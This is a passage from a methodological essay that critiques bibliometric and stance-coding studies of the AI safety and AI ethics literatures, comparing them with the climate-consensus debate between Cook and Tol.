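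Deciding what counts as a critique also caused trouble. A reader of the 2024 edition asked the reviewers to remove Adam Gleave's critique of guaranteed safe AI, an approach that seeks mathematical guarantees about what a system will do, because the critique gave no detailed reasons. The reviewers kept it and noted the complaint in a footnote. The same reader pointed out that a listed "critique" by Nate Soares was really a summary of the plan, as Soares says in the text. The reader had reported this stance error under the 2023 edition, so it went uncorrected for a year. Another reader found that one critique's author seemed to have deleted it, a risk that reviewers of journal articles seldom face.

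The 2025 edition contained a worse error. A commenter from AE Studio, a company with an entry in the review, reported that the titles listed for its three publications did not exist, although the links led to real work. The listed critique, "The 'Alignment Bonus' is a Dangerous Mirage", did not exist either, and its web address was a placeholder. This was more serious than the false titles because the review recorded a criticism of AE Studio that had no source. The commenter blamed a language model. Arb Research had limited its models to simple tasks and said that people had closely watched the results.

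## Co-authorship between AI safety and AI ethics

Kirchner's clusters sort texts by subject, so opponents who write about the same subject are grouped together. Bibliometric researchers can also study who writes papers with whom. This approach seems promising for one of the best-known disputes around AI, between the AI safety and AI ethics research communities. AI ethics deals with fairness, accountability and the harms AI does now. The two communities overlap, and people draw the border between them in different places.

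Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, describe two complaints that keep the AI safety and AI ethics communities apart. Critics of AI safety say that worry about unlikely catastrophes takes money, talent and attention away from people AI already harms. Critics of AI ethics say that calls for justice or inclusion are often too vague for an engineer to build into a model. Roytburg and Miller, computer scientists who want the communities to work together, set out to measure how far apart the two are.

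### Two keyword lists and a language model

The study started with all papers published from 2020 to 2025 at 12 conferences: four on AI and machine learning, five on language processing, and three on ethics or safety. It left out preprints, partly because they have not passed peer review and partly because the same work often appears first on arXiv and then at a conference. Journals, company reports and forum posts are also missing.

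| Step | Papers left |
|---|---|
| All proceedings | 102,329 |
| Contain at least one keyword | 11,831 |
| Accepted by a language model | 6,442 |

Roytburg and Miller compiled 114 keywords for safety, such as "reward hacking" and "loss of control", and 102 for ethics, such as "algorithmic bias" and "hate speech". Their appendix lists only about 80 of each, but the version they published in July 2026 links to the code and data.

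They tested the keywords on 225 hand-labelled papers. The lists caught 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers. These rates are probably higher than they would be on other papers, because the test papers came from the same surveys as the keywords. The lists also had high false alarm rates, at 41% for safety and 56% for ethics. They therefore had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash read each title and abstract and decide whether the main topic was AI safety or AI ethics. Two people who checked a sample of its decisions agreed closely with each other (a kappa of 0.925) and with the model.

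This is good evidence that the right papers got in, but the safety and ethics labels came from the keywords. Each paper received a score:

score = safety keywords matched / all keywords matched

A paper that scores 1 counts as pure safety, one that scores 0 as pure ethics, and anything in between as mixed. Roytburg and Miller scored each author the same way, using all of that author's papers.

| Label | Papers | All authors | Authors with two or more papers |
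|---|---|---|---|
| Pure safety | 2,874 (44.6%) | 9,634 (46.5%) | 1,233 (27.0%) |
| Pure ethics | 2,959 (45.9%) | 7,264 (35.1%) | 1,003 (22.0%) |
| Mixed | 609 (9.5%) | 3,792 (18.3%) | 2,328 (51.0%) |
| All | 6,442 | 20,690 | 4,564 |

The labels depend heavily on vocabulary. "Interpretability" is a safety keyword and "transparency" an ethics keyword, though Roytburg and Miller note that both areas study models whose workings people cannot see. The safety list also includes "testing" and "validation", so a fairness paper that mentions validation could count as mixed. The language model had already assigned each accepted paper to safety or ethics by its main topic. Comparing the labels with those assignments would have been a natural check, but Roytburg and Miller do not report doing so.

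The labels also don't separate people who fear extinction from people who do not. Roytburg and Miller describe safety research as centred on highly capable systems, deception and existential risk. But, for example, they told the model to accept a method that makes a chatbot less likely to produce harmful content, and many engineers work on such methods without any view about extinction.

In the table, 51% of repeat authors are mixed, meaning they have used words from both lists. If people with exactly two papers had picked them at random from the corpus, about 59% would be mixed, and the share would be higher for people with more papers. So authors do specialise, but 51% is still surprisingly high for two communities with a "schism" between them.

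### Homophily and the mixed authors

Homophily is the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves. Roytburg and Miller measure it as the share of collaborations that are between authors in the same group. Their network links authors who have written a paper together, and includes only the 4,564 authors with two or more papers.

They found an overall homophily of 83.1% and concluded that over four in five collaborations join authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics". Of the links involving a safety researcher, 73.5% lead to another safety researcher. The equivalent figure for ethics researchers is 68.2%.

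It looks wrong that the overall figure is higher than both group figures, since an average could not be. The explanation is that a link between a safety author and an ethics author counts once in the overall figure but appears in both group figures. For every 100 such cross-group links, the percentages imply about 277 safety links and 214 ethics links:

- Safety: 277 / (277 + 100) = 73.5%
- Ethics: 214 / (214 + 100) = 68.2%
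- Overall: (277 + 214) / (277 + 214 + 100) = 83.1%

The calculation works only if there are exactly two groups. It also reproduces the other nine sets of homophily figures that Roytburg and Miller give, to within about a tenth of a percentage point. Roytburg and Miller therefore cannot have counted mixed authors, who make up half of the network, as a separate group, and they do not explain how they handled these authors.

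How a review classifies mixed authors matters a good deal. An invented network might have 20 links, of which 7 join authors of the same group, 1 joins a safety author to an ethics author, and 12 involve at least one mixed author.

| Treatment of the 12 mixed links | Homophily |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 7 / 8 = 87.5% |
| Count them as links that are not within a group | 7 / 20 = 35% |
| Assign each mixed author to the nearer side, which puts, say, 9 of the 12 links within a group | 16 / 20 = 80% |

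The same collaborations can thus describe two closed camps or a field where most people work with someone in the middle.

Roytburg and Miller's definitions rule out the first treatment. An author is pure safety only if none of the author's papers contains an ethics keyword, and pure ethics only if none contains a safety keyword. Every paper in the corpus contains at least one keyword, so if a pure safety author and a pure ethics author wrote a paper together, at least one of them would become a mixed author. The two kinds of pure author therefore cannot be directly linked, and a network of pure authors would have a homophily of 100% regardless of who wrote papers together.

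Since the reported figure is 83.1%, Roytburg and Miller must have put at least some mixed authors on one side, presumably the one their keywords lean towards. The figure then measures links between authors who lean the same way, and "exclusively focused" cannot be right because many of these authors have worked on both subjects.

If the same authors had kept the same number of links but had ignored which side the other person leaned towards, about 51% of links would have fallen within a group, well below the observed 83%. But some of the difference comes from the labelling method. A paper by ten authors creates 45 links at once, and if it contains many safety keywords, it also moves all ten authors towards the safety side.

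The study's tests do not account for this. Roytburg and Miller compared their network with two null models, randomised versions that show what to expect if group membership made no difference. One shuffles the labels among the authors but keeps the links, and the other changes whom each author is linked to but keeps their number of links. They ran each model 1,000 times and report that homophily as high as they observed would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. However, both models break the connection between a paper's keywords and the people who wrote it, so they were bound to show less homophily. A fairer test would shuffle the labels among the papers, recompute each author's score and then count the links.

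Roytburg and Miller also built a network linking papers that share an author. Homophily in this network is 71.2% overall, 61.6% for ethics papers and 46.5% for safety papers. A safety paper is therefore slightly more likely to share an author with an ethics paper than with another safety paper. Roytburg and Miller attribute the lower homophily to a few "bridge" authors who publish on both sides. That may be right, but it is hard to reconcile with their description of the literature as deeply insular.

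### Paths and bridges

Two authors who have never written together may still be linked by a shared co-author or a longer chain of co-authors. Each link is called a hop. The table gives the share of author pairs that such a chain connects.

| Pair | Within 3 hops | Within 5 hops | Within 7 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and safety | 4.1% | 23.6% | 40.0% |
| Ethics and ethics | 2.3% | 15.0% | 29.5% |
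| Safety and ethics | 1.8% | 16.9% | 33.8% |

Roytburg and Miller compare the last row with the average of the first two. The gap is statistically significant at five hops (16.9% against 19.3%) but not at seven. Averaging the first two rows hides the fact that, within five hops, an ethics author is more likely to reach a safety author than another ethics author. Roytburg and Miller stress that 21.5% of safety-ethics pairs would connect if the labels were shuffled, but pairs of ethics authors fall even further short of that figure. The table suggests that safety authors form a fairly tight network and ethics authors a looser one, perhaps because ethics authors work in smaller or more scattered teams. This pattern is weak evidence of a gap between safety and ethics.

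Roytburg and Miller found that 58.0% of the shortest co-authorship chains between safety and ethics authors pass through the 1% of authors with the most co-authors.

| Share of safety-ethics paths through | Real network | Shuffled labels | Changed links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| Top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| Top 5%, after removing 200 authors | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

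With shuffled labels, the top 1% still carry 52.9% of the paths. Well-connected people would lie between almost any two groups in this network, so most of the concentration has nothing to do with safety and ethics. (The abstract attributes more than 85% of the bridging connections to 5% of papers, but the table counts authors.)

Roytburg and Miller also removed the best-connected authors from the network to see how fragile the connection is. After they removed 100 people, the share of paths through the top 1% fell to zero in the real network and in both null models, probably because the removal included everyone in the top 1%, which is only about 46 people. Roytburg and Miller write that connectivity drops much faster in the real network than in the null models, but their table shows a smaller drop in the real network. The share of paths through the top 5% falls by 37 percentage points there,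 compared with 39 in the null model with shuffled labels and 59 in the one with changed links.

A second co-authorship map shows how much the choice of papers matters. *What holds AI safety together?* maps 200 AI safety papers that social science PhD students picked by hand, aiming for what practitioners regard as the canon. Over 95% of the 1,815 authors belong to one connected network. Many of the papers are by large teams, which connect many people at once. The sample has nine different authors for every paper, compared with three in Roytburg and Miller's corpus. A commenter pointed out that fellowship programmes, one of which had contributed to about 185 papers, draw mentors from other institutions. Adding the programmes' papers might change which institutions appear central.

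### Grouping documents by their references

Citations can show contact between researchers who have never worked together. *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) uses them to map the literature on existential risk and global catastrophic risk. A global catastrophic risk is one of a disaster that would kill a significant part of humanity or badly damage well-being worldwide. AI is one of several dangers this literature covers.

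On 3 July 2024 they searched OpenAlex, a free catalogue similar in scope to Scopus, for documents containing "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk". This produced 3,437 documents. They then used bibliographic coupling, which treats two documents as similar if they cite the same works:

link strength = sum, over all shared references, of 1 / (number of times the data set cites that reference)

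When two papers cite the same work, the strength of their link increases by 1 divided by the number of papers in the data set that cite that work. If 200 papers cite *Superintelligence*, it adds only 1/200 to the link between any two of them, while a report cited by only two papers adds 1/2 to theirs. This keeps famous books from creating strong links among all the papers that cite them.

VOSviewer, the program that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh used for their word map, grouped the documents by the strength of these links. Jehn and colleagues dropped very small clusters and documents with little or no connection to the rest. They then read titles and abstracts and removed clusters that most of the team considered off topic, such as those in which "existential risk" referred to a patient's illness. This left 1,105 documents in ten clusters. One contains the field's founding texts, and the others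 deal with AI, climate change, pandemics, governance, food security after a catastrophe, transhumanism (the use of technology to overcome human limits), risk management, reasoning about risk, and new biotechnologies.

The field grew from about 10 documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. Authors in the United States and Britain contribute around 60% of the publications, and about three-quarters of all authors are men. A small group of people wrote most of the documents in the founding and food security clusters, so document counts there largely reflect the output of a few institutes. Seth Baum, one of the two most prolific authors overall, also appears repeatedly among the sixteen articles McLean reviewed.

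As with Kirchner's five clusters, the number of clusters depends on the analysts' choices, and Jehn and colleagues used VOSviewer's default settings. *Declining Modularity of Intellectual Bases During the Emergence of Research Areas* (2026) gives an extreme example from co-citation, a related method that links two papers when later papers cite both. Raising the number of joint citations needed for a link reduced the number of communities in one network from 652 to 3.

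For a study of disagreement, the contents of the AI cluster are more interesting than the number of clusters. The cluster includes McLean's review of AGI risks and many other papers about the dangers of AI. It also includes papers by Müller and Cannon, Ćirković, and Asp, who criticise the case for existential risk from AI and would rather focus on other dangers, such as nuclear weapons or biotechnology. These sceptics are in the same cluster because they cite the work they criticise. The cluster also contains authors who disagree with each other about giving AI systems legal or moral standing.

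Nuclear war, by contrast, has no cluster. Jehn and colleagues report that most research on it shares few references with the literature on catastrophic risk, although scholars have studied it for about as long as human-caused climate change. Experts on nuclear war work in a different tradition and read different work, but nobody would infer from this that they doubt it would be a catastrophe.

Bibliographic coupling links documents by their shared references, so it also misses informal writing without a reference list, such as some forum posts and newspaper columns. Jehn and colleagues looked through the unconnected documents by hand and added back a few they considered important.

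### Contact and disagreement

Sociologists have argued for years about whether citation networks can reveal disagreement. In *The temporal structure of scientific consensus formation*, Shwed and Bearman (2010) found that divisions within the citation network lose importance as scientists settle a question. Their examples include the findings that smoking causes cancer and that coffee does not. Shwed and Bearman point out in *Symmetry Is Beautiful* that this kind of measure requires no expert judgement. That would make it useful for AI risk, because a reviewer would not have to decide who is right, or even understand the arguments.

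Bruggeman, Traag and Uitermark (2012) objected in *Detecting Communities through Network Data* that people who do not cite each other may work on different things, and that some citations are attacks. When they marked hostile citations as negative links, a small share of them changed the communities considerably. They concluded that without this distinction, the communities in a citation network are specialised subfields, not opposing camps. This fits both of Jehn's cases, the sceptics in the AI cluster and the missing experts on nuclear war.

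*Bibliometric Evidence for a Hierarchy of the Sciences* describes shared references more hopefully, as "perhaps the most direct expression of scholarly consensus". They may well express a consensus about which works matter, but Jehn's AI cluster shows that authors can cite the same works and still reject each other's conclusions.

A much more bitter dispute also shows that low homophily can go with a complete clash of beliefs. Rotundo and Ausloos (2010), in *Organization of networks with tagged nodes and biased links*, mapped citations among 37 supporters of intelligent design, the idea that living things show signs of a deliberate designer, and 40 defenders of Darwinian evolution. Of the 281 links, 119 (42%) crossed between the camps, mostly from defenders of evolution citing their opponents. By Roytburg and Miller's measure, homophily in this network is 58%, far below the 83% for safety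 and ethics, although creationists and biologists are no closer to agreement. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because citing someone is easier than writing a paper together.

Researchers are less likely to write a paper with their opponents than to cite them. Even so, co-authors need to agree only on the paper. Someone who fears extinction from AI and someone who finds the idea absurd could both sign a study of how chatbots respond to dangerous requests. Two researchers with identical views may also never meet because one works in a law school and the other in a machine-learning laboratory.

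Roytburg and Miller suggest that the two complaints, about distraction and about vagueness, underlie the separation they found. Their data cannot test this, since the network would look the same if the cause were funding, training or a habit of writing with nearby colleagues. They acknowledge that they measure "social and institutional separation", and conclude that the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual. The network does not establish that either, because the data don't include the researchers' beliefs.

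Separation may still affect beliefs indirectly. People who rarely work together have fewer chances to change each other's minds or discover that they agree, so a reviewer could reasonably look for misunderstandings between groups with little contact. To find out whether such groups disagree, the reviewer would have to distinguish friendly from hostile links. In *Echo Chambers Are Defined by Conflict, Not Isolation*, Keuchenius, Törnberg and Uitermark used machine learning to do this for Twitter debates about a Dutch cultural controversy. For citations between safety and ethics papers, the reviewer would have to code the stance of each citing passage.

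A network can also help a reviewer decide whom to read. The 2,328 mixed authors would be a good place to start, because many of them have published on both subjects and may have had to take a position on how the two relate. Their solo papers would be more informative than their joint ones, which may leave out whatever the co-authors could not agree on.

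## Coding whether papers endorse or contest a claim

Co-authorship and citations show which researchers are in contact, but not what they believe. To map positions, a person or a program has to read the papers and record the stance each one takes. The best-known large-scale attempt to do this concerns the causes of global warming, and most of the problems critics discussed also arise in coding papers on AI risk.

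### The 97% figure for climate papers

In *Quantifying the Consensus on Anthropogenic Global Warming in the Scientific Literature* (2013), Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues examined how many climate papers accept that humans are causing global warming. They searched Web of Science for articles from 1991 to 2011 on "global warming" or "global climate change" and kept 11,944. A team of 24 volunteers, recruited through the website Skeptical Science, rated the abstracts on a seven-point scale, which ranged from stating that humans are the main cause of recent warming to stating that they cause less than half of it. Nearly every abstract was rated by two volunteers, who did not see the authors' names or the journal.

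About two-thirds of the abstracts (66.4%) took no position. Another 3,896 endorsed human causation, 78 rejected it, and an estimated 40 called the cause uncertain. The famous 97% leaves out the abstracts without a position:

3,896 / (3,896 + 78 + 40) = 97.1%

| What the percentage covers | Share that endorses |
|---|---|
| All abstracts | 32.6% |
| Abstracts that take a position | 97.1% |
| All papers rated by their own authors | 62.7% |
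| Papers that take a position, according to their own authors | 97.2% |

The last two rows come from a second study, in which Cook and colleagues emailed 8,547 authors and asked them to rate their own papers based on the full text. Only 14% replied, but their ratings cover 2,142 papers. More than half of the papers whose abstracts had seemed neutral endorsed human causation, according to their authors.

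Among these 2,142 papers, the volunteers found 12 abstracts that rejected human causation, but authors rating their own papers classed 39 as rejecting it. Endorsements rose by a much smaller factor, from 791 to 1,342. A reviewer who codes only abstracts may therefore miss a larger share of the objections than of the endorsements.

### Tol's criticism and the reply

In *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the literature*, the economist Richard Tol (2014) criticized Cook and colleagues' sample, raters and arithmetic. He wrote that he had no doubt that the literature overwhelmingly supports human causation, but argued that they had failed to demonstrate it.

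Tol's best objection concerns implied endorsements. Cook and colleagues counted an abstract as an endorsement if it merely took human-caused warming for granted, for example by calling carbon storage in soil important for mitigating climate change. Three-quarters of their endorsements (2,910 of 3,896) were implied. Tol replied that an expert on carbon taxes who assumes that emissions warm the planet provides no evidence that they do. The share of endorsements was about 99% in papers on the effects of climate change and ways to limit it, and about 93% in the rest, which covered measurement, modelling, basic climate science and past climates. That is still a large majority, but the difference shows that the result depends partly on how many papers come from people who had no reason to question the claim.

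Tol's own estimate of 91% is much weaker. He calculated that 6.7% of the final ratings were still wrong, and assumed that correcting them would shift abstracts in the same way from every point on the scale. Because the group without a position was so large, this moved about 300 abstracts from "no position" to "rejects". Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues pointed out in *Reply to ‘Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming’* (2014) that these rejections did not exist. Only 1.8% of the raters' disagreements about abstracts without a position had ended in a rejection. With the corrections distributed as they had been in practice, the estimate stayed at 97%.

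Tol also compared the volunteers' ratings with the authors' ratings of the same papers. Kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, was only 0.10, and at most 0.26 with partial credit for near misses. Cook and colleagues answered that an abstract and a full paper can legitimately receive different ratings. This is true, and it explains how the two totals could be almost identical (97.1% and 97.2%) when so many individual ratings differed. Nearly all the papers that changed category moved between "no position" and "endorses", which hardly affects a percentage that excludes neutral papers and includes very few rejections. If opinion had been split 60 to 40, differences in individual ratings could have changed the totals much more. A map of who holds which view also needs the individual labels to be right.

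### What silence means

The two sides also disagreed about how to interpret papers that take no position. *Consensus on consensus* (Cook, Oreskes and colleagues, 2016), a later reply to Tol, objected to treating silence as a failure to endorse. By that standard, it argued, there would be no consensus on plate tectonics either, since geologists writing about earthquakes generally do not state that continents move.

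This argument works for climate science because other evidence, including surveys of climate scientists, shows that most accept that humans are causing climate change. It does not work for existential risk from AI because that question is not settled. A machine-learning researcher who does not mention extinction may think it likely, think it absurd, or never have considered it. Leaving out the silent papers is no safer, because the remaining papers come from people who chose to write about the subject. A reviewer of AI risk should report the silent papers as a separate group, give its size, and ask the authors what they think if their views matter to the result.

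Tol's objection to implied endorsements also applies to AI safety. Someone who proposes a way to control a dangerous AI system implies that such systems could exist, but may think them very unlikely.

### Two scores for 3,555 papers

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh tried something similar for AI in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*. They asked how papers on AI safety deal with AI ethics, and vice versa. The October 2026 version covers 3,555 papers. A language model read each paper's title and abstract and, for all but 19 papers, the full text. Reading the full text avoids the worst weakness of the climate study.

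The model gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4.

- **Engagement** measures how directly a paper discusses the other field's positions or the tensions between the fields. A paper scores 1 if it never addresses the other field as a field, 2 if it mentions it in passing, 3 if the discussion is a major thread and 4 if it is the central topic.
- **Integration** measures how far a paper brings the concerns of both fields together. A paper scores 1 if it stays within one field or treats the other only as an opponent, and 4 if it builds a joint method, definition or policy proposal that serves both.

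Merely using a technique from the other field does not count as engagement. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh chose four-point scales so that the model could not default to a middle score in unclear cases. They treated scores of 1 and 2 as low and combined the two scales into four "modes".

| Mode | Engagement | Integration | AI ethics papers | AI safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 96.0% | 94.8% |
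| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | 24 (1.4%) | 48 (2.7%) |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 21 (1.2%) | 38 (2.1%) |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 26 (1.5%) | 6 (0.3%) |

Disengagement accounted for 95.4% of the papers, and the other three modes together accounted for 163 papers. Of those 163, 72 were in compartmentalized coexistence, which means that they scored low on engagement. Only the remaining 91, or 2.6% of all papers, discuss the other field's positions at any length.

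Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as refusing to engage with the other side or withdrawing from it, but the model's scores don't measure refusal. A paper on another subject gets the same two low scores. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that disengaged papers tend to be narrow technical or empirical work. Someone who tests whether a ranking of job applicants is fair has little reason to discuss the loss of control over AI. The 95.4% therefore has the same problem as the 66.4% of climate abstracts without a position, since it combines people who avoid a dispute with people who had no reason to mention it.

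"Radical confrontation" is also a stronger term than the scores justify. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define it as mainly trying to discredit or delegitimize the other side. But under their scoring, a paper qualifies if it discusses the other field at length without combining the two, so a courteous rebuttal could qualify as well as a polemic. Their examples include both. One ethics paper warns policymakers about "speculative fiction masquerading as expertise", while one safety paper argues on philosophical grounds that language models may be able to hold beliefs after all.

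### Agreement after reading the model's reasons

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked the scores by rating 272 papers themselves. These were all 172 papers that the model had first placed in the three rarer modes, plus 100 random papers from the disengaged group. Their agreement with the model was modest, with a kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. Where the scores differed, they read the model's explanation and changed their own score if they found the explanation justified. Kappa then rose to 0.68 for engagement and 0.62 for integration.

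Their limitations section describes the later figures as the result of "independent human verification", but that description fits only the earlier ones. Once the human raters had read the model's reasons, their scores depended partly on the model, so the increase shows that the raters found some of its reasons persuasive.

Changing a few labels can raise kappa substantially. Suppose a person and a model each label 50 of 100 papers "high" and 50 "low", and agree on 74. Chance agreement is 50%, so kappa is (0.74 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.48. If the person then switches to the model's label on 10 of the 26 disputed papers, five in each direction, they agree on 84 and kappa is 0.68. Kappa rises by the same amount whether the model's labels for those ten papers were right or its explanations were just persuasive. This is a particular concern because language models are good at producing plausible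 explanations, including for wrong answers.

Reading the explanations was still worthwhile, because a person who skims a long paper can easily miss the paragraph that matters. The final labels are probably better than either the model's or the humans' first attempt. The human raters did not simply defer to the model, since the number of papers in the rarer modes fell from 172 to 163. But the coding stopped being a test of reliability once the raters saw each other's work. A new reader who had seen neither set of scores could have tested the final labels.

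Similarly, the climate raters disagreed on 33% of the endorsement ratings at first and on 16% after comparing their reasons anonymously. A third person decided the rest. Both teams published their initial figures. Tol later complained in *Comment on ‘Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming’* (2016) that Cook and colleagues had not explained how they kept the raters independent or prevented earlier results from influencing later ratings. He added that clarifying this would establish their study as the best estimate of the consensus.

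Some of Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's early disagreements with their model may have been harmless. If their kappas compare the full four-point scores, a paper that one rater scored 1 and the other scored 2 counts as a disagreement, even though both scores are low and lead to the same mode. A kappa for the modes would have been more useful.

The choice of papers to check is a bigger limitation. The humans read every paper that the model had put in a rarer mode, so they could catch any wrongly placed there. But they read only 100 of the roughly 3,360 papers that the model had called disengaged. Even if all 100 had been labelled correctly, up to 3% of the rest could be mislabelled (at 95% confidence). That would be about 100 overlooked papers, compared with the 163 they found.

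### Four stances toward risks and remedies

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh next examined what the 163 papers say about particular risks and remedies. They had OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol read the papers one at a time in random order, building a codebook as it went. The model then read the papers again in a different order, applying and revising the codebook. This produced 94 codes, such as "AI power-seeking" and "AI labor exploitation", which the model grouped into 15 themes. Each time it applied a code to a paper, it also recorded one of four stances.

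| Stance | Toward a risk | Toward a remedy | Share of 1,254 codings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorses | Treats it as serious | Advocates or adopts it | 70.89% |
| Qualifies | Accepts it under certain conditions | Accepts it under certain conditions | 26.32% |
| Describes | Reports it without taking a position | Reports it without taking a position | 1.44% |
| Contests | Calls it overstated or misframed | Calls it inadequate or harmful | 1.36% |

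This scheme is well suited to mapping disagreement because it separates papers that summarise a claim from those that support it, and it can record the qualified agreement that many authors would give. The model also had to state the paper's position in a sentence and copy out supporting passages, which makes its decisions easy to check.

The results are nevertheless surprising, because the two fields are well known for their quarrels and 32 of the 163 papers are in the group called radical confrontation. Only 17 codings (1.36%) are "contests", so at least 15 of those 32 papers contest no risk or remedy, by the model's coding. If one leaves out the qualified and descriptive codings, 889 of the remaining 906 (98%) are endorsements, slightly more than the share of climate papers that accept human causation.

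Nobody has independently checked the stances. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say they lacked the time and resources to do so. The same model did the second reading, using its own codebook, so it would tend to repeat any systematic mistake. The low kappas for the first two scores are also a reason for caution, because judging a paper's stance toward one of 94 codes seems no easier than judging whether it discusses another field.

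### How an attack can count as an endorsement

The objections may be missing because the model recorded them as endorsements of other codes. Several codes in the codebook cover criticism. "Critical examination of AI concepts and narratives" applies to 26 papers, including 9 of the 32 confrontational ones, and "Misleading claims about AI capabilities and safety" applies to 10 of the 32. An author who dismisses talk of extinction as hype endorses both, because the author recommends critical examination and considers misleading claims a real problem.

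In their published instructions, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh told the model not to create separate codes for opposing positions on the same risk. They also told it to code what a paper argues against, so a paper calling a risk overstated or a distraction would receive the code for that risk with the stance "contests" or "qualifies". In a later step, the model was supposed to merge any codes that still captured opposite sides of one question.

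If the model followed these instructions, the attack on extinction talk would receive three codings:

1. "Misleading claims about AI capabilities and safety": endorses
2. "Critical examination of AI concepts and narratives": endorses
3. "Catastrophic and existential AI risks": contests

Even with perfect coding, a paper written only to reject a claim could have twice as many endorsements as objections. The model applied almost eight codes to the average paper, so endorsements would usually outnumber objections by even more. If each of the 32 confrontational papers had exactly one "contests" coding, and no other paper had any, "contests" would make up only 2.6% of all codings.

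The instructions also allow the model to record an attack as "qualifies", so it may have followed the rule even though it coded few papers as "contests". But only 5 of the 32 confrontational papers have the code for catastrophic and existential risks, though some of the others may argue about something else, such as whether machines can make moral decisions. Someone could settle this by reading the 26 papers coded for critical examination and checking whether each also has an entry for the claim it criticises. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh have published their annotated data, so this would take a few days.

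Most of the codes also describe things that hardly anybody opposes. The model applied "Safety-oriented AI evaluation and benchmarking" to 67% of the papers in compartmentalized coexistence and 49% of those in critical bridging. "Technical safety interventions" is about as common. A paper counts as endorsing a remedy if it merely adopts it, so running a safety test is enough. Similarly, some of the climate abstracts counted as endorsing human causation because they discussed how to reduce emissions.

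The disagreement between AI safety and AI ethics is largely about priorities. A critic can accept that a future AI system might escape control and still argue that governments should deal with biased software first. The model could record this argument as endorsing both risks. Its instructions asked it to code criticism of how others rank risks, but none of the codes it applied to three or more papers is about which risks should come first.

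For these reasons, the share of all codings is a poor measure of disagreement, and it would be better to take one claim at a time. The code for catastrophic and existential risks applies to 21 of the 163 papers. Counting how many of those 21 endorse, qualify or contest the claim would be more informative than averaging over 94 codes. Twenty-one papers are too few for a reliable percentage, but a reviewer could read and describe each one.

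The 26% of codings marked "qualifies" also deserve more attention than the 1.36%. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh report that both fields most often qualify or contest claims under the theme "Technical protection is conditional, not sufficient". The fields agree that technical safeguards work only under certain conditions but disagree about which ones. For example, methods for making language models less toxic can bias them against marginalized groups, according to one paper. Labeling all such cases "qualifies" does not distinguish minor reservations from serious objections.

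### Comparing the two fields

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh conclude that ethics papers are more than four times as likely as safety papers to reject the other field's framing outright (1.48% against 0.34%). The difference is statistically significant, but the counts are small (26 ethics papers and 6 safety papers), and the two collections came from very different sources.

The ethics papers are those published since 2018 at two conferences, AIES and FAccT, which accept philosophy, law and social criticism as well as technical work. The safety papers are the 383 from the earlier review plus later additions from laboratories and individual researchers. Many of the safety papers are technical, and an attack on another field would be out of place in them. The collection also has no forum posts, where safety researchers often answer their critics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh themselves suggest that radical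 confrontation is rarer in papers than on online forums.

They also compare only the papers that refer to the other field at all, which partly answers this objection. Among these, 5.5% of the ethics papers and 0.9% of the safety papers are confrontational. This comparison excludes most purely technical papers, and a large difference remains. The difference supports the view that ethics researchers are more openly critical in formal publications, but it cannot show which side is more hostile overall.

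A paper's origin also affected the coding directly, because the instructions specified which collection the paper came from and which field the model should treat as the "other" one. AIES publishes some work by people who worry about catastrophic risk, and the model had to treat such a paper as an ethics paper. If its author defended AI safety against critics from AI ethics, the model would have reversed the two sides. The climate raters, by contrast, did not know where an abstract had appeared.

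Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also compared the themes and, for 14 of the 15, found no significant difference between any two of the three rarer modes. They take this as a sign that papers engaging with the other field draw on a common set of themes. But with groups of 32, 59 and 72 papers, a test can easily miss a real difference. For example, the theme about catastrophe and its framing appears in 44% of the confrontational papers, 44% of the bridging papers and 21% of those in compartmentalized coexistence, but this twofold difference was not significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

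They read the confrontational papers and found that much of the dispute is about how capable AI can become, and less of it is about moral values. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), for instance, Raji and colleagues argue that fears of losing control presume a level of functioning that deployed systems often lack. This kind of objection can go out of date as AI improves, while one based on justice may not. Reviewers should therefore record the year with each stance and not assume that the authors still hold it.

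Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge many of their study's limits, including that sorting papers into two fields is a simplification, that coding cannot fully capture an author's intentions or the depth of a discussion, and that any annotation by people or language models may be biased. They say they aimed to find problems the two fields could work on together, and deliberately set aside differences that may be irreconcilable. This aim is reasonable, but it makes the low rate of objections a poor guide to how much the fields disagree. They ask for a shared vocabulary that separates disputes about facts from conflicts of values, but their four stances do not make this distinction.

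### Papers that do not specify their claim

Coding a stance also requires a claim clear enough to accept or reject. In *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, Dönmez and Falenska (2026) found that papers often lack one. They surveyed research on sociotechnical alignment in the ACL Anthology, a large archive of papers on language processing. This research tries to make AI systems behave in socially desirable ways, such as being fair and respectful.

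They started with 37,260 abstracts from 2022 to 2025 and kept those with at least two of their keywords, such as "alignment", "value" and "preferences". After they removed clusters of papers on unrelated topics, such as medicine and code generation, 790 remained. Three annotators read the titles and abstracts, and 281 papers passed the final selection.

The annotators then noted each paper's alignment target, meaning the behaviour its authors wanted from the system. They wrote their own labels, such as "toxicity" or "humor", and were told to write "underspecified" if the abstract did not clearly state a target. "Underspecified" was the most common label. The annotators also reported that authors used key terms, including "values", "safety" and "fairness", in substantially different senses.

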